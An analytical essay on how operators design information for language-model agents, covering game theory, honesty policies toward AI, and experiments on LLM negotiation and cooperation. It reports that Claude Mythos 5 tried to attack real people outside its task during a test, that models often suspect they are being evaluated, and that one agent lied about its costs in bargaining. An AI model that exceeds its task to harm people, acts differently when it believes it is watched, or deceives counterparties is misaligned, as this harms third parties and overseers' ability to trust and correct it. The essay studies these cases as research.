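Suppose β is −1/5, where full disclosure is the best policy. When the operator publishes θ, each agent chooses θ/1.2. Welfare would be higher if each chose θ/1.4, because neither agent takes into account the harm its load does to the other. An operator that has just measured θ would therefore like to publish six sevenths of the true value. If β were +1/4, the agents would respond too weakly, and the operator would like to publish 1.5 times the true value.

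Neither lie works once the agents expect it. If they know the operator publishes six sevenths of θ, they will scale the figure back up, which gives the operator a reason to publish an even smaller fraction. The operator prevents this by committing to a rule.

Honesty is unusually easy to sustain in the running example. With β at −1/2, welfare is highest when the total load equals θ. If only agent 1 listens to the operator, it chooses θ when told the truth, so the operator has no reason to lie. Targeted disclosure then gives the full welfare of 1/2 without commitment, as long as agent 2 ignores whatever it hears. The operator also has no reason to lie when it uses the opposite-noise signals, because the total load is already θ.

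### What survives without commitment

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send, unverifiable and not bound by any commitment. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can convey some information when the sender's and receiver's interests are close. The sender can credibly report which range a figure falls in, but not the exact figure, and the ranges get fewer as interests diverge. In the paper's best-known example, the figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no information gets through if the sender wants an action at least 1/4 higher than the receiver does.

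In the case with β = −1/5, the operator could replace the exact figure with a public status page that shows only "high" or "low". It would never want to show "low" when θ is positive, because welfare is always higher if the loads move in the same direction as θ. This page achieves 64% of the welfare of full disclosure. A four-level page, divided at 0 and about ±1.48, is also credible and achieves 84%. At θ = 1.48 the operator is indifferent between the top two levels, and above that it prefers the top one.

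However, cheap talk always has another equilibrium, in which the agents ignore the page and the operator has no reason to make it informative. The page can therefore influence the agents only if they expect it to be informative.

### Partial commitment

Real agents may be able to check some of what an operator does. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study a receiver that can check how often each message appears but not whether each message was correct. They call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by tampering with its messages without changing how often each one appears.

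Full disclosure passes this test when β is −1/5. If the operator published six sevenths of θ, the figures would have a variance of 0.73 instead of 1, which an agent could detect after roughly a hundred readings. If the operator has to keep the frequencies of the figures unchanged, it can only reassign them among the states, and welfare is highest when the highest figures go with the highest states, as they do under truthful reporting.

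The test is harder to pass when the sender would like to swap its messages. Lin and Liu's example is a seller who knows the quality of each item and values the good ones more. The seller gains by moving the label "good" from good items to bad ones, keeping the number of "good" labels the same. The seller therefore can't credibly convey any useful information, even though a seller who could commit would reveal everything. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every policy is credible. For example, a prosecutor who cares only about the number of convictions gains nothing by swapping which defendants the evidence incriminates.

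*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers a different weakness, in which the sender commissions a report under an announced rule but can, with some probability, rewrite the result. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who can rewrite the evidence would always make it incriminating. The judge convicts on incriminating evidence only if it is produced against at most 3/7 of innocent defendants. If the chance of rewriting is below 3/7, the prosecutor can compensate by commissioning an investigation that incriminates fewer innocent defendants, and still convicts 60% of all defendants. If the chance is even slightly above 3/7, no investigation can persuade the judge, and the conviction rate falls to zero.

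An operator's credibility may therefore matter little until it crosses a threshold, after which it is decisive. Lipnowski and colleagues also show that a weaker institution can help the receiver, because the sender has to provide better information to be believed.

### A laboratory test of commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether people respond to commitment as the theory predicts. The state was the colour of a ball, which was red with probability 1/3 and otherwise blue. The receiver earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red.

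The sender first chose a plan for what to say about each colour, and could revise its message after seeing the ball. The receiver knew the chance that the original plan would bind, which was 20%, 80% or 100% depending on the treatment. The sender could say anything in some treatments, while in others it could stay silent but not lie.

The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. The table shows how often the receiver should guess red.

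| Chance that the plan binds | Sender can say anything | Sender can't lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | One third of the time |
| 100% | Two thirds of the time | Two thirds of the time |

When the sender can lie and is rarely bound by its plan, the message "red" means little and the receiver should always guess blue. With full commitment, the sender can say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes the message just accurate enough for the receiver to follow. When the sender cannot lie and is rarely bound by its plan, it reveals any red ball it sees, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue and learns everything. Full commitment makes these messages less informative because the sender can promise to stay silent about red balls too.

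The subjects' behaviour moved in the predicted directions, so people respond to commitment. But some senders acted as if they did not understand what commitment allowed them to do. They revealed too much when they could not lie and too little when they could. As a result, verifiable messages conveyed more information than unverifiable ones even where the theory predicts no difference.

This suggests that an operator who has made the commitment can still gain from letting agents verify readings. But the evidence comes from people, and language-model agents have a reason for doubt that the human subjects did not.

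### Agents that suspect a test

Developers routinely test AI models in invented situations, and recent models often suspect it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic said in November 2026 that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

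Neither finding measures how often the model doubts a genuine dashboard. The AISI cases were tests, so the suspicion was correct, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's own report that is closer to what an operator needs. In 43% of audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

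The running example shows how much harm doubt could do. Suppose the readings are genuine, but each agent thinks its reading follows the announced rule with probability p and is otherwise a made-up number, and expects its neighbour to be equally sceptical.

| Probability each agent gives to a genuine reading | Welfare, full disclosure | Welfare, opposite noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
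| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate doubt helps under full disclosure, in the same way as the underreaction described earlier, but it only does harm under opposite noise, because the agents' response was already right.

An agent that doubts whether the whole situation is real is in a different position from one that doubts only its reading. If the service is invented, the agent's load on it harms nobody, so only the case where everything is real matters. The agent should therefore follow the signal as if it had no doubts. According to cheema, Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

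Models do not always reason this way. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Disbelief therefore explains only part of the behaviour, and a more believable environment might not have prevented the attack.

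### A record of honesty towards AI systems

Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that developers should decide in advance when they will be honest with AI systems, then build a record of keeping to it. The main purpose is to make deals possible, for instance paying a model for evidence that its goals differ from its developer's. Finnveden makes three proposals, which can work separately or together:

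- Developers never lie in situations where an honest deal would be valuable, and never stage fake versions of them.
- Developers choose a particular string of text and tell only the truth to a model when that string is present. They filter the string out of other people's messages.
- Developers compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping, especially if someone deceived them.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated administrators could use the honesty markers. The company would log every use, an officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter, and staff who exposed violations would be protected from retaliation. Public discussion of the policy could enter the training data of later models, which might recognise the discussion as too extensive to fake.

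Such a policy would cover the developer's statements, but an operator is usually a different company. Redwood Research's essay suggests that outside users could get access to the honesty string if they let the developer audit their requests to check for lies. An operator could then use the string to vouch for its description of a disclosure rule. The readings could still be noisy, as long as the operator truthfully states how much noise they contain.

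#### Objections

The most practical objection is that honesty restricts research. Developers put models in strange situations to help predict what they will do elsewhere, and some useful experiments involve false offers or fictional companies. Finnveden accepts this restriction for a narrow set of situations but would still allow traps that test whether a model seizes power when it can. He judges that an earlier experiment on models with hidden behaviours broke the proposed rule, because it resembled a real negotiation and nobody followed through when the model confessed.

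A model may also have no good way to verify the honesty policy. It cannot easily check a cryptographic signature without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with. Forethought acknowledges that a model aware of past deception might reasonably suspect that the policy is itself part of an experiment. Making the policy very prominent in the model's instructions could help, but it might distract the model from ordinary work or spoil tests that require it to believe something false.

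Credible communication also conflicts with security testing. If a model must resist every possible deception, its developers need to test it on false promises, including ones that carry the honesty markers. Finnveden argues that a developer must then choose between a model it can test on everything and one it can communicate with credibly, and he expects that few models will need to serve both purposes.

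These objections make a general promise of honesty difficult, but an operator needs agents to believe only a few statements about a rule. It can also give them evidence that doesn't depend on trust, for example by publishing each value of θ after the loads are fixed, so that agents can compare their past readings with the actual values. If θ changes independently from round to round, agents learn nothing about the next value from the published ones.

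### Whose aims the signals serve

Even if agents believe the operator, the operator may use its signals for a bad aim, because changing a few weights in the semidefinite program is enough to change its objective.

Smolin and Yamashita use their method to find the signals that most divide a group whose members each try to forecast an uncertain state. These signals tell exactly half of the group the truth and the rest nothing. If we measure polarisation as the sum of squared differences between every pair of forecasts, this works because informing k out of n people creates k(n − k) pairs that disagree, which is largest when k is half of n. With ten people, informing five creates 25 such pairs and informing one creates nine.

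No other signals can divide the group more on this measure, even if they give each member a different noisy reading. But nobody has heard anything false, and half the members have perfect information, so checking each message for accuracy would not reveal the designer's aim.

Signals can also favour producers over consumers. The running example describes two competing firms if we read θ as demand, each agent's load as its output, and the price as θ minus half of total output. The firms' profits then equal the agents' payoffs. Consumer surplus is a quarter of the square of total output, so information affects consumers through the variance of total output. The table shows each side's average gain compared with no disclosure.

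| What the firms see | Firms | Consumers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact demand | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Demand with opposite errors | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The signals that maximise "welfare" among the two agents raise profits by 0.06 and leave consumers worse off by 0.19. They do this by making output respond less to demand, not by raising the average price, which signals cannot change here. Full disclosure is best for consumers and for society as a whole, so an operator that counted only the two agents' payoffs would choose the wrong policy.

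A small change in how much weight the designer gives each group's gains can also change the signals abruptly. In the earlier price-setting example, as the platform gives consumers more weight, the recommended prices jump from moving together to moving in opposite directions. Smolin and Yamashita warn that the objectives of pricing algorithms can change much faster than those of people, so such jumps could destabilise a market.

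### Withholding and deceiving

An operator might defend these schemes by saying it withholds information but never lies. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, try to make that distinction precise for a single receiver. A sender hides information truthfully if each state always produces the same message but several states share one, as when a status page shows only "high" or "low". It spreads misinformation, in their sense, if it sometimes sends different messages in the same state and so mixes that state up with others.

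By this definition, opposite-noise signals are misinformation, and so is the prosecutor's investigation, since it sometimes incriminates an innocent defendant and sometimes clears one. Kazıklı and colleagues give conditions under which banning such randomness would make the sender worse off.

Adding noise to a signal does not seem to make it deceptive when the rule that generates it is public. An agent that reads "3, with an error of variance 1" knows how unreliable the number is and can form the right estimate. The same number would deceive the agent if it were labelled "the value of the service". It matters more whether the operator follows the announced rule and whether the agents can understand and use the announcement.

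An operator can also do harm without lying. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to persuade another model to support a claim by choosing what to reveal. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive, and reinforcement learning made a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones. The model being persuaded was fairly small (Llama 3.1 8B), so stronger agents may be harder to persuade.

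### Favouritism and hidden failures

Targeted disclosure also makes favouritism possible, because the operator decides who benefits. In the running example, total welfare is the same whichever agent the operator informs, so even a small bribe could determine its choice, and an auditor who checked only total welfare would not detect it. The public lottery described earlier makes favouritism easier to detect, but only if the agents can check the draw.

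When each agent sees only its own reading, some failures can't be detected by any agent. Suppose the operator promises the readings θ + ε and θ − ε but sends θ + ε to both agents, through a bug or on purpose. Each reading is as accurate as promised, and even an agent that later learned θ would find the errors in its own readings normal. Each agent still plays half its reading, so the total load becomes θ + ε and welfare falls from 1/2 to zero.

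The agents might notice that the service was performing badly, but neither could tell why from its own readings. Finding the cause requires comparing both agents' readings, and if the agents do this while the scheme is running, the scheme stops working. After an outage, each owner would have a log that looked accurate but no evidence of what the other agent saw.

### Publishing, auditing and simplifying the rule

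The operator already has to publish its signalling rule, because the signals don't work otherwise. It should also publish its objective, including whose payoffs count and how much, because readers cannot easily infer the objective from a table of covariances. Publication makes the operator accountable for the rule it chose but doesn't prove that the operator followed that rule.

An outside auditor could check that by comparing the true values, the noise and every agent's readings after each round. The operator could also commit to its random numbers beforehand by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, then reveal the numbers after the round. A language model may struggle to verify a fingerprint by itself, but its owner can do so with ordinary software.

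What an auditor is allowed to see and publish matters as much as its skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an auditor who saw only an operator's summary of its disclosure rule could not have found the duplicated noise in the example above. The auditor would need the raw logs and the right to publish its findings.

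Full disclosure is a simpler rule that leaves less to audit. Every agent sees the same figure and can compare it with the others' at any time, which would expose both favouritism and duplicated noise. In the running example, full disclosure loses 0.06 in welfare, a small loss for a rule that agents can check themselves. On the ring of four with βd = −0.6, it loses a quarter of the achievable welfare, which makes the case for a more complicated rule with an outside auditor much stronger.

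## Experiments that change what language-model agents observe

Full disclosure is the easiest rule to check, but agents may use the extra information in ways that leave the group worse off. Researchers have begun to test this on language models by keeping the agents' payoffs fixed and changing only what each agent sees. More information raised the group's total gains in some experiments and cut them by more than a third in others.

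### Exact values in trade, bargaining and auctions

The broadest test covers ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of each model trade, bargain and bid against one another. Each agent was told to maximise its own gains and knew its own valuations. Under coarse disclosure, it also got a hint about the others' valuations, such as which of two goods its partner preferred. Under full disclosure, it saw the others' exact valuations.

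In the trading game, two agents swap units of two goods and can exchange up to eight messages. Suppose agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, and values them at 45 and 55 per unit. Agent B holds one unit of X and two of Y, and values them at 95 and 5. The total gain is highest if A trades its two X for B's two Y, but A gets only 20 of the 200. If A gives only one X for the two Y, its gain rises to 65 and the total falls to 150. B still gains 85, so it might well accept.

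If A knows only that B prefers X, it can find the first trade but cannot tell whether B would accept the second. With B's exact values, A can see that B would still gain. In one such market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents swapped two units for two under coarse disclosure and one for two under full disclosure. With no information about each other's values, they swapped only one unit for one and achieved half of the possible gains.

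The table shows how the agents did on average, as a percentage of the highest possible total gains.

| Game | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
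| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Exact values can help agents find a good deal, but they can also help one agent take a larger share of it. Erdogan and colleagues separate these effects by scoring both the best offer either agent made and the final outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 made better offers and reached better outcomes under full disclosure. GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the gains from rankings alone, so exact values could add little. When agent B had more room to profit at the group's expense, GPT-6 Sol agents made more counteroffers that did this, up from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Agent B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum, while agent A's fell by 22.5.

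Aggressive offers do not always lower the total, however. GPT-6 Luna made more of them under full disclosure too, yet its total gains rose.

#### Why auctions broke down

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time and cannot revise it. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

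Suppose a seller's cost is 30 and a buyer's value is 80. If they know little about each other, the seller might ask 40 and the buyer might bid 70, so they trade. If the seller knows the buyer's value and the buyer knows the seller's cost, the seller might ask 70 and the buyer might bid 40, so they don't trade and both get nothing.

Erdogan and colleagues found that under full disclosure, sellers running on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. Total gains fell for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rules still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, and the losses came from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

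When everyone knows all the values, many prices can be equilibria, and each side prefers a different one. Agents that cannot talk may have no way to settle on the same price, so this is not simply a failure to best-respond. Full disclosure can therefore remove uncertainty about values but leave agents unsure what the others will do.

In 15 auctions with four of the models, giving exact values only to the buyers reduced the sellers' share of the realised gains, and giving them only to the sellers raised it. Each side therefore has reason to want the information, even where total gains fall if both sides have it.

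#### More agreement on less equal terms

In the bargaining game, a seller and a buyer negotiate the price of one item. Erdogan and colleagues score each agreement from zero to one by how evenly it splits the gains, with one for an equal split. With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

Whether this outcome is worse depends on the designer's objective. Every price that benefits both sides of a given sale creates the same total gain, so a designer who measures welfare as the sum of the payoffs should welcome the extra agreements, though one who cares about equality might not.

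In the shortest version, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. The theory also predicts that a first mover that knows the other's value should take nearly all the gains. One that knows only that some profitable price exists should, given the probabilities in the prompts, name a price that the other rejects half the time. Full disclosure should therefore produce more agreement and a more unequal split. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 97.3% of the gains under full disclosure, compared with 68.8% under coarse disclosure.

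Longer negotiations led to more even terms for several models. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's score for its agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score, which counts failed negotiations as zero, for seven of the ten models.

#### When different models meet

Results for copies of one model may not apply to a market with several different models. Erdogan and colleagues therefore paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another. In auctions, all six pairings did 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points worse under full disclosure. These included all three pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gained from full disclosure when it faced only copies of itself.

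The trading results were closer to those for single models. Exact values raised total gains by 11 to 24 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was paired with Grok 4.3, both of which had also benefited on their own. GPT-5.1 paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points when one side had more room to profit at the group's expense, and hardly changed otherwise. In bargaining, every pairing gained from full disclosure when there was little to divide, but those that included GPT-5.1 lost 13 to 28 points when there was a lot.

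An operator would therefore have to test the combinations of models its customers use, and test them again when the customers change models.

#### When detail helps, and who should receive it

Agents benefited more from exact values when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure. GPT-5.1's total gains, which full disclosure had reduced with two goods, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. The ten-good markets also offered different opportunities to profit at the group's expense, so the number of goods was not the only difference.

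Agents can also inform each other. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, extending a trading conversation from two messages to twelve raised their gains by 30.6 points, compared with only 2.8 points under full disclosure. An operator that withholds values but lets agents talk may therefore hide less than it thinks, although agents can lie. In one bargaining session, a seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, claiming it was below cost, and the buyer believed the claim.

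Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested the effect of conversation in a supply-chain negotiation by allowing only numerical offers in some runs, while keeping each side's private information fixed. Without conversation, GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gains rose from 42% to 51%, while the larger Gemini models' results shifted towards sellers. Removing conversation can therefore shift gains towards either side, depending on the model.

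Exact values may be most useful to someone outside the negotiation. In another test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave the values to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise total gains. The mediator proposed one trade, which each agent could accept or reject. It came close to the maximum with exact values, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse values than with exact ones. The mediator resembles a designer that sees everything and passes on only a recommendation. But it also replaced the negotiation with a single offer, so the improvement did not come from information alone.

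These results are limited because all the main runs used low reasoning effort, and reasoning greatly improved belief updating in the experiments described earlier. The confidence intervals cover differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. Some of the benefit of exact values may also come from preventing simple mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 5.6% of bargaining sessions under coarse disclosure, but never under full disclosure.

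### Letting agents see what others did

An operator can also control whose past actions each agent sees. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The experiment consisted of 1,080 episodes, in each of which the copies played one of six games for 20 rounds.

By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as "the bar was overcrowded". The experimenters then added observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The links changed only what agents observed, and all agents could still affect one another. The table compares total welfare with no links and with all 90 possible links. Total welfare weights early rounds slightly more than later ones, and the numbers are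 comparable only within a row.

| Game | What each agent chooses | No links | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A safe option or an unknown one that turns out to be better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum-guessing | A number, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | A safe reward, or a larger one that needs all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
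| Threshold public goods | The same, but the pool pays nothing until it reaches a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Congestion | Staying at home, or going to a bar that is pleasant only with fewer than seven people | 192 | 125 |

More observation helped in the discovery and sum-guessing games and had no clear effect in the stag hunt. It hurt in the other three games, where an agent can gain at the group's expense. Outcomes changed unevenly between the two extremes. In the threshold game, for example, welfare fell as Ilami and Heydari added links, recovered almost completely at around 70 links, then fell to its lowest point at 90.

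The effect can be large, as in the public-goods game. Each agent has 20 tokens per round, and each token it contributes returns half a token to that agent but five to the group. The welfare figures imply that agents contributed about 13 tokens each with no links and about 6 with all links present.

The congestion result is less impressive than it looks, because the agents did badly under every condition. Welfare would have been about 820 if six agents had gone to the bar in every round. With all the links, it was slightly below the 128 that the group would have got if everyone had stayed at home throughout.

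#### Why observation helped or hurt

Ilami and Heydari explain this by imitation. If agents copy what they see, observation spreads whatever most of them are already doing. This helps when most are trying a better option and does harm when most are contributing less.

They checked this against the decision logs. In five games, agents moved towards the earlier actions of the agents they could see, after accounting for the rest of the group. In the congestion game, where agents choose whether to go to a bar, they moved away from those actions, which makes sense for an agent trying to avoid a crowd. But if many agents see a full bar and all stay home, the bar is empty the next night.

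#### Who should see whom

Ilami and Heydari also fixed the number of links at 40 and compared four networks. One had a few highly connected hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, and one mixed the whole group well. The fourth, a "barbell", had two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. The barbell had the lowest average welfare in all three games where observation could do harm, 13% to 33% below the best network. In the stag hunt and sum-guessing, the choice of network made no clear difference.

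This is surprising, because a narrow bridge should slow the spread of bad behaviour. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster instead settles into its own bad habits, with little outside influence to correct them. Biologists and economists often find that clusters protect cooperation, but in their models successful strategies displace unsuccessful ones, which did not happen here.

The evidence that the barbell network performed worst is strong only in the public-goods game, where it scored 6,189 and the next worst network scored 8,032. In the threshold game the scores were 3,110 and 3,135, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The barbell also differed from the other networks in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which feature was responsible for its low scores.

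The broader pattern comes from one small model and six games, only one of which is a congestion game. With three games on each side, even a perfect split between helpful and harmful gives a p-value of 0.05. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the games in pilot runs until information could affect the outcome, so the effects may differ in size in other settings. They present the pattern as a regularity in this group of agents that needs testing on other models.

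### A manager that adapts what it shows

The best information to show an agent may depend on how the group is behaving. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a manager to choose what each agent saw in each round, with the agents' total score as the reward. Twenty Llama 3 70B agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network. The manager could not change payoffs or force agents to cooperate.

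| What each agent sees | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| The last round with this partner | 62% |
| The last round, plus its own and this partner's long-run records | 11% |
| The last round, plus its own and its neighbours' long-run records | 76% |
| Whichever of these the manager chooses | 88% |

Agents that saw a partner's full record were less forgiving, so one bad start could ruin a relationship. Seeing their neighbours' overall record could make them more forgiving. After a round in which both sides defected, agents that saw only that round cooperated about half the time. They always cooperated if they were also told that they and their neighbours "often" cooperated, and never did if told that both "rarely" cooperated. A manager can exploit this by showing the neighbourhood's record when it is good and hiding it when it is bad.

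An agent that understood what the manager was doing might stop responding as intended. If the manager shows the record only when it is good, the agent could infer that a missing record is bad. The example prompt does not mention a manager, so the agents had no announced rule to infer this from. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which discusses a later version of the study, explains that the manager trains offline and then applies a policy that depends on the current situation. An operator could therefore publish the policy and test whether the gains persist when agents know it.

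The results in the table come from only ten runs per condition. The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When Chen and colleagues asked agents with no history to act as if they were taking part in the scenario, first-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to about half, a change as large as many of the differences between disclosure policies.

### How agents interpret what they see

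Limited observation can also change behaviour by giving agents false beliefs about one another. *The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models agents that reason a limited number of steps ahead and mostly see others who reason almost as far as they do.

In one game, players each choose a number between 0 and 100 and try to match two thirds of the average choice. Some players choose at random and average 50. Players who expect an average of 50 choose 33.3. If there are three such players for every two who choose at random, a player who thinks one step further and sees the whole population expects an average of 40 and chooses 26.7. In an opaque network, the same player sees almost only players who choose 33.3, so it overestimates how sophisticated the others are and chooses 22.2.

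Ebrahimi and colleagues show that, with strategic complements, opacity can raise total effort because agents treat an unrepresentative group as typical and so overestimate how sophisticated their rivals are. In the linear-quadratic games, by contrast, no signals could raise average effort. When the goal is coordination, transparency works better than opacity because it reduces the variation in what agents do. These results are theoretical and do not show whether language-model agents make the same mistake.

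Showing agents a limit on their requests can change how much they ask for. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, the first paper from the POLIS research programme, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. The system capped every request at 30, but only some agents could see the cap. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were instructed to serve their own side, seven out of 256 requested exactly 30 when they saw the cap, and none did when they didn't. Among those instructed to maximise total welfare, the number rose from two without the cap visible to 16 with it.

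The effect is small, and it disappeared when agents received a short instruction to request only what the task needed. But the cap was the same in both conditions, so operators may slightly change demand just by publishing their limits. In a later exploratory comparison with one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, showing the cap to agents that aimed at total welfare lowered efficiency from 96% to 90%.

Agents may also fail to make the inferences that would make information useful to them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 sellers know what service a buyer needs and the buyer does not, as with a mechanic and a car owner. In some markets, the buyer could verify which service it received, so the seller could not charge for a different one. In theory, this doubles the market's total income, because buyers can compare the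 seller's profit on each service and avoid sellers with a reason to cheat. But the GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked for low prices and ignored profit margins. Over repeated rounds, markets with verification did no better than unregulated ones.

### Restricting competitors' data in rent-pricing software

Regulators have already tried to limit what pricing algorithms observe. The Justice Department and its fellow plaintiffs alleged that RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords, relied on confidential data shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. On November 24, 2025, the department filed a proposed judgment to settle its case, subject to the court's approval.

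*DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, explains that under the settlement terms, live recommendations could use only the landlord's own data and public information. But RealPage could still train its models on competitors' confidential data if that data was at least 12 months old and did not come from an active lease. The Justice Department's explanation adds that RealPage could not survey the market for confidential data to use in its recommendations.

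Older data is less informative because conditions change. For example, if the correlation between rental demand in one month and the next were 0.9, year-old data would remove only about 8% of the uncertainty about demand today.

In a single round of the linear-quadratic pricing games, though, restricting data would not lower rents on average, because signals cannot change average actions. The case for the restriction depends on repeated play. A landlord that can quickly see a competitor's rent cut can match it, so the competitor has less reason to cut. Even with repeated play, keeping prices high may not require confidential data. The language-model firms in the earlier Cournot experiments did so while seeing only market totals and their own results. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, made a similar objection in response to the settlement, arguing in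 comments quoted by Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

Besides restricting data, the settlement covers meetings at which landlords share information and software features that could align competitors' rents. Its terms are not evidence that rents fell afterwards, and any fall would be hard to attribute to the data rules alone.

A group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a private case, a federal court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

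### Where the experiments agree with the theory

The experiments fit the theory best when the agents share a goal. Extra information cannot hurt a team whose members use it as well as possible, and observation helped in both the discovery and the sum-guessing games. Actions in sum-guessing are strategic substitutes, meaning that an agent should choose a low number if it expects high numbers from the others. Since observation helped there too, strategic substitutes alone do not make information harmful. In the linear-quadratic games, a negative β means both that agents want to do less when others do more and that they harm each other, but only the first is true of sum-guessing.

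The congestion game has both features, and more observation reduced welfare there. The theory also predicts a reduction when competition is strong enough to put β below the disclosure threshold. The reason is similar, since agents with the same information tend to react in the same way. But the payoff from the bar drops suddenly when the seventh agent arrives, so the game has no single β to compare with the threshold.

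The public-goods result is harder to reconcile with the theory. An agent that cares only about its payoff in the current round should contribute nothing, whatever it sees. The Qwen agents contributed generously when they could not see one another, and observation brought them closer to the selfish equilibrium. A more strategic model might contribute little from the start, so observation could not reduce its contributions much. If agents expect to meet again, theory more often suggests that observation supports cooperation, because agents can punish those who stop contributing. In this experiment, imitation seems to have outweighed any such effect.

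The theory also does not easily explain why exact values help one model and hurt another in the same market. The models had the same payoffs and instructions, so they must have differed in how they reasoned, what they expected of each other, or which goals they actually pursued. An operator that knew every payoff would still need to measure how its customers' agents respond.

### Why these are not tests of the optimal signals

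The optimal signals give agents information about an uncertain state, but Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game has no such state. Its agents instead learn about past behaviour, so their actions in one round become information for the next. The operator chooses whose behaviour each agent sees, but not the behaviour itself.

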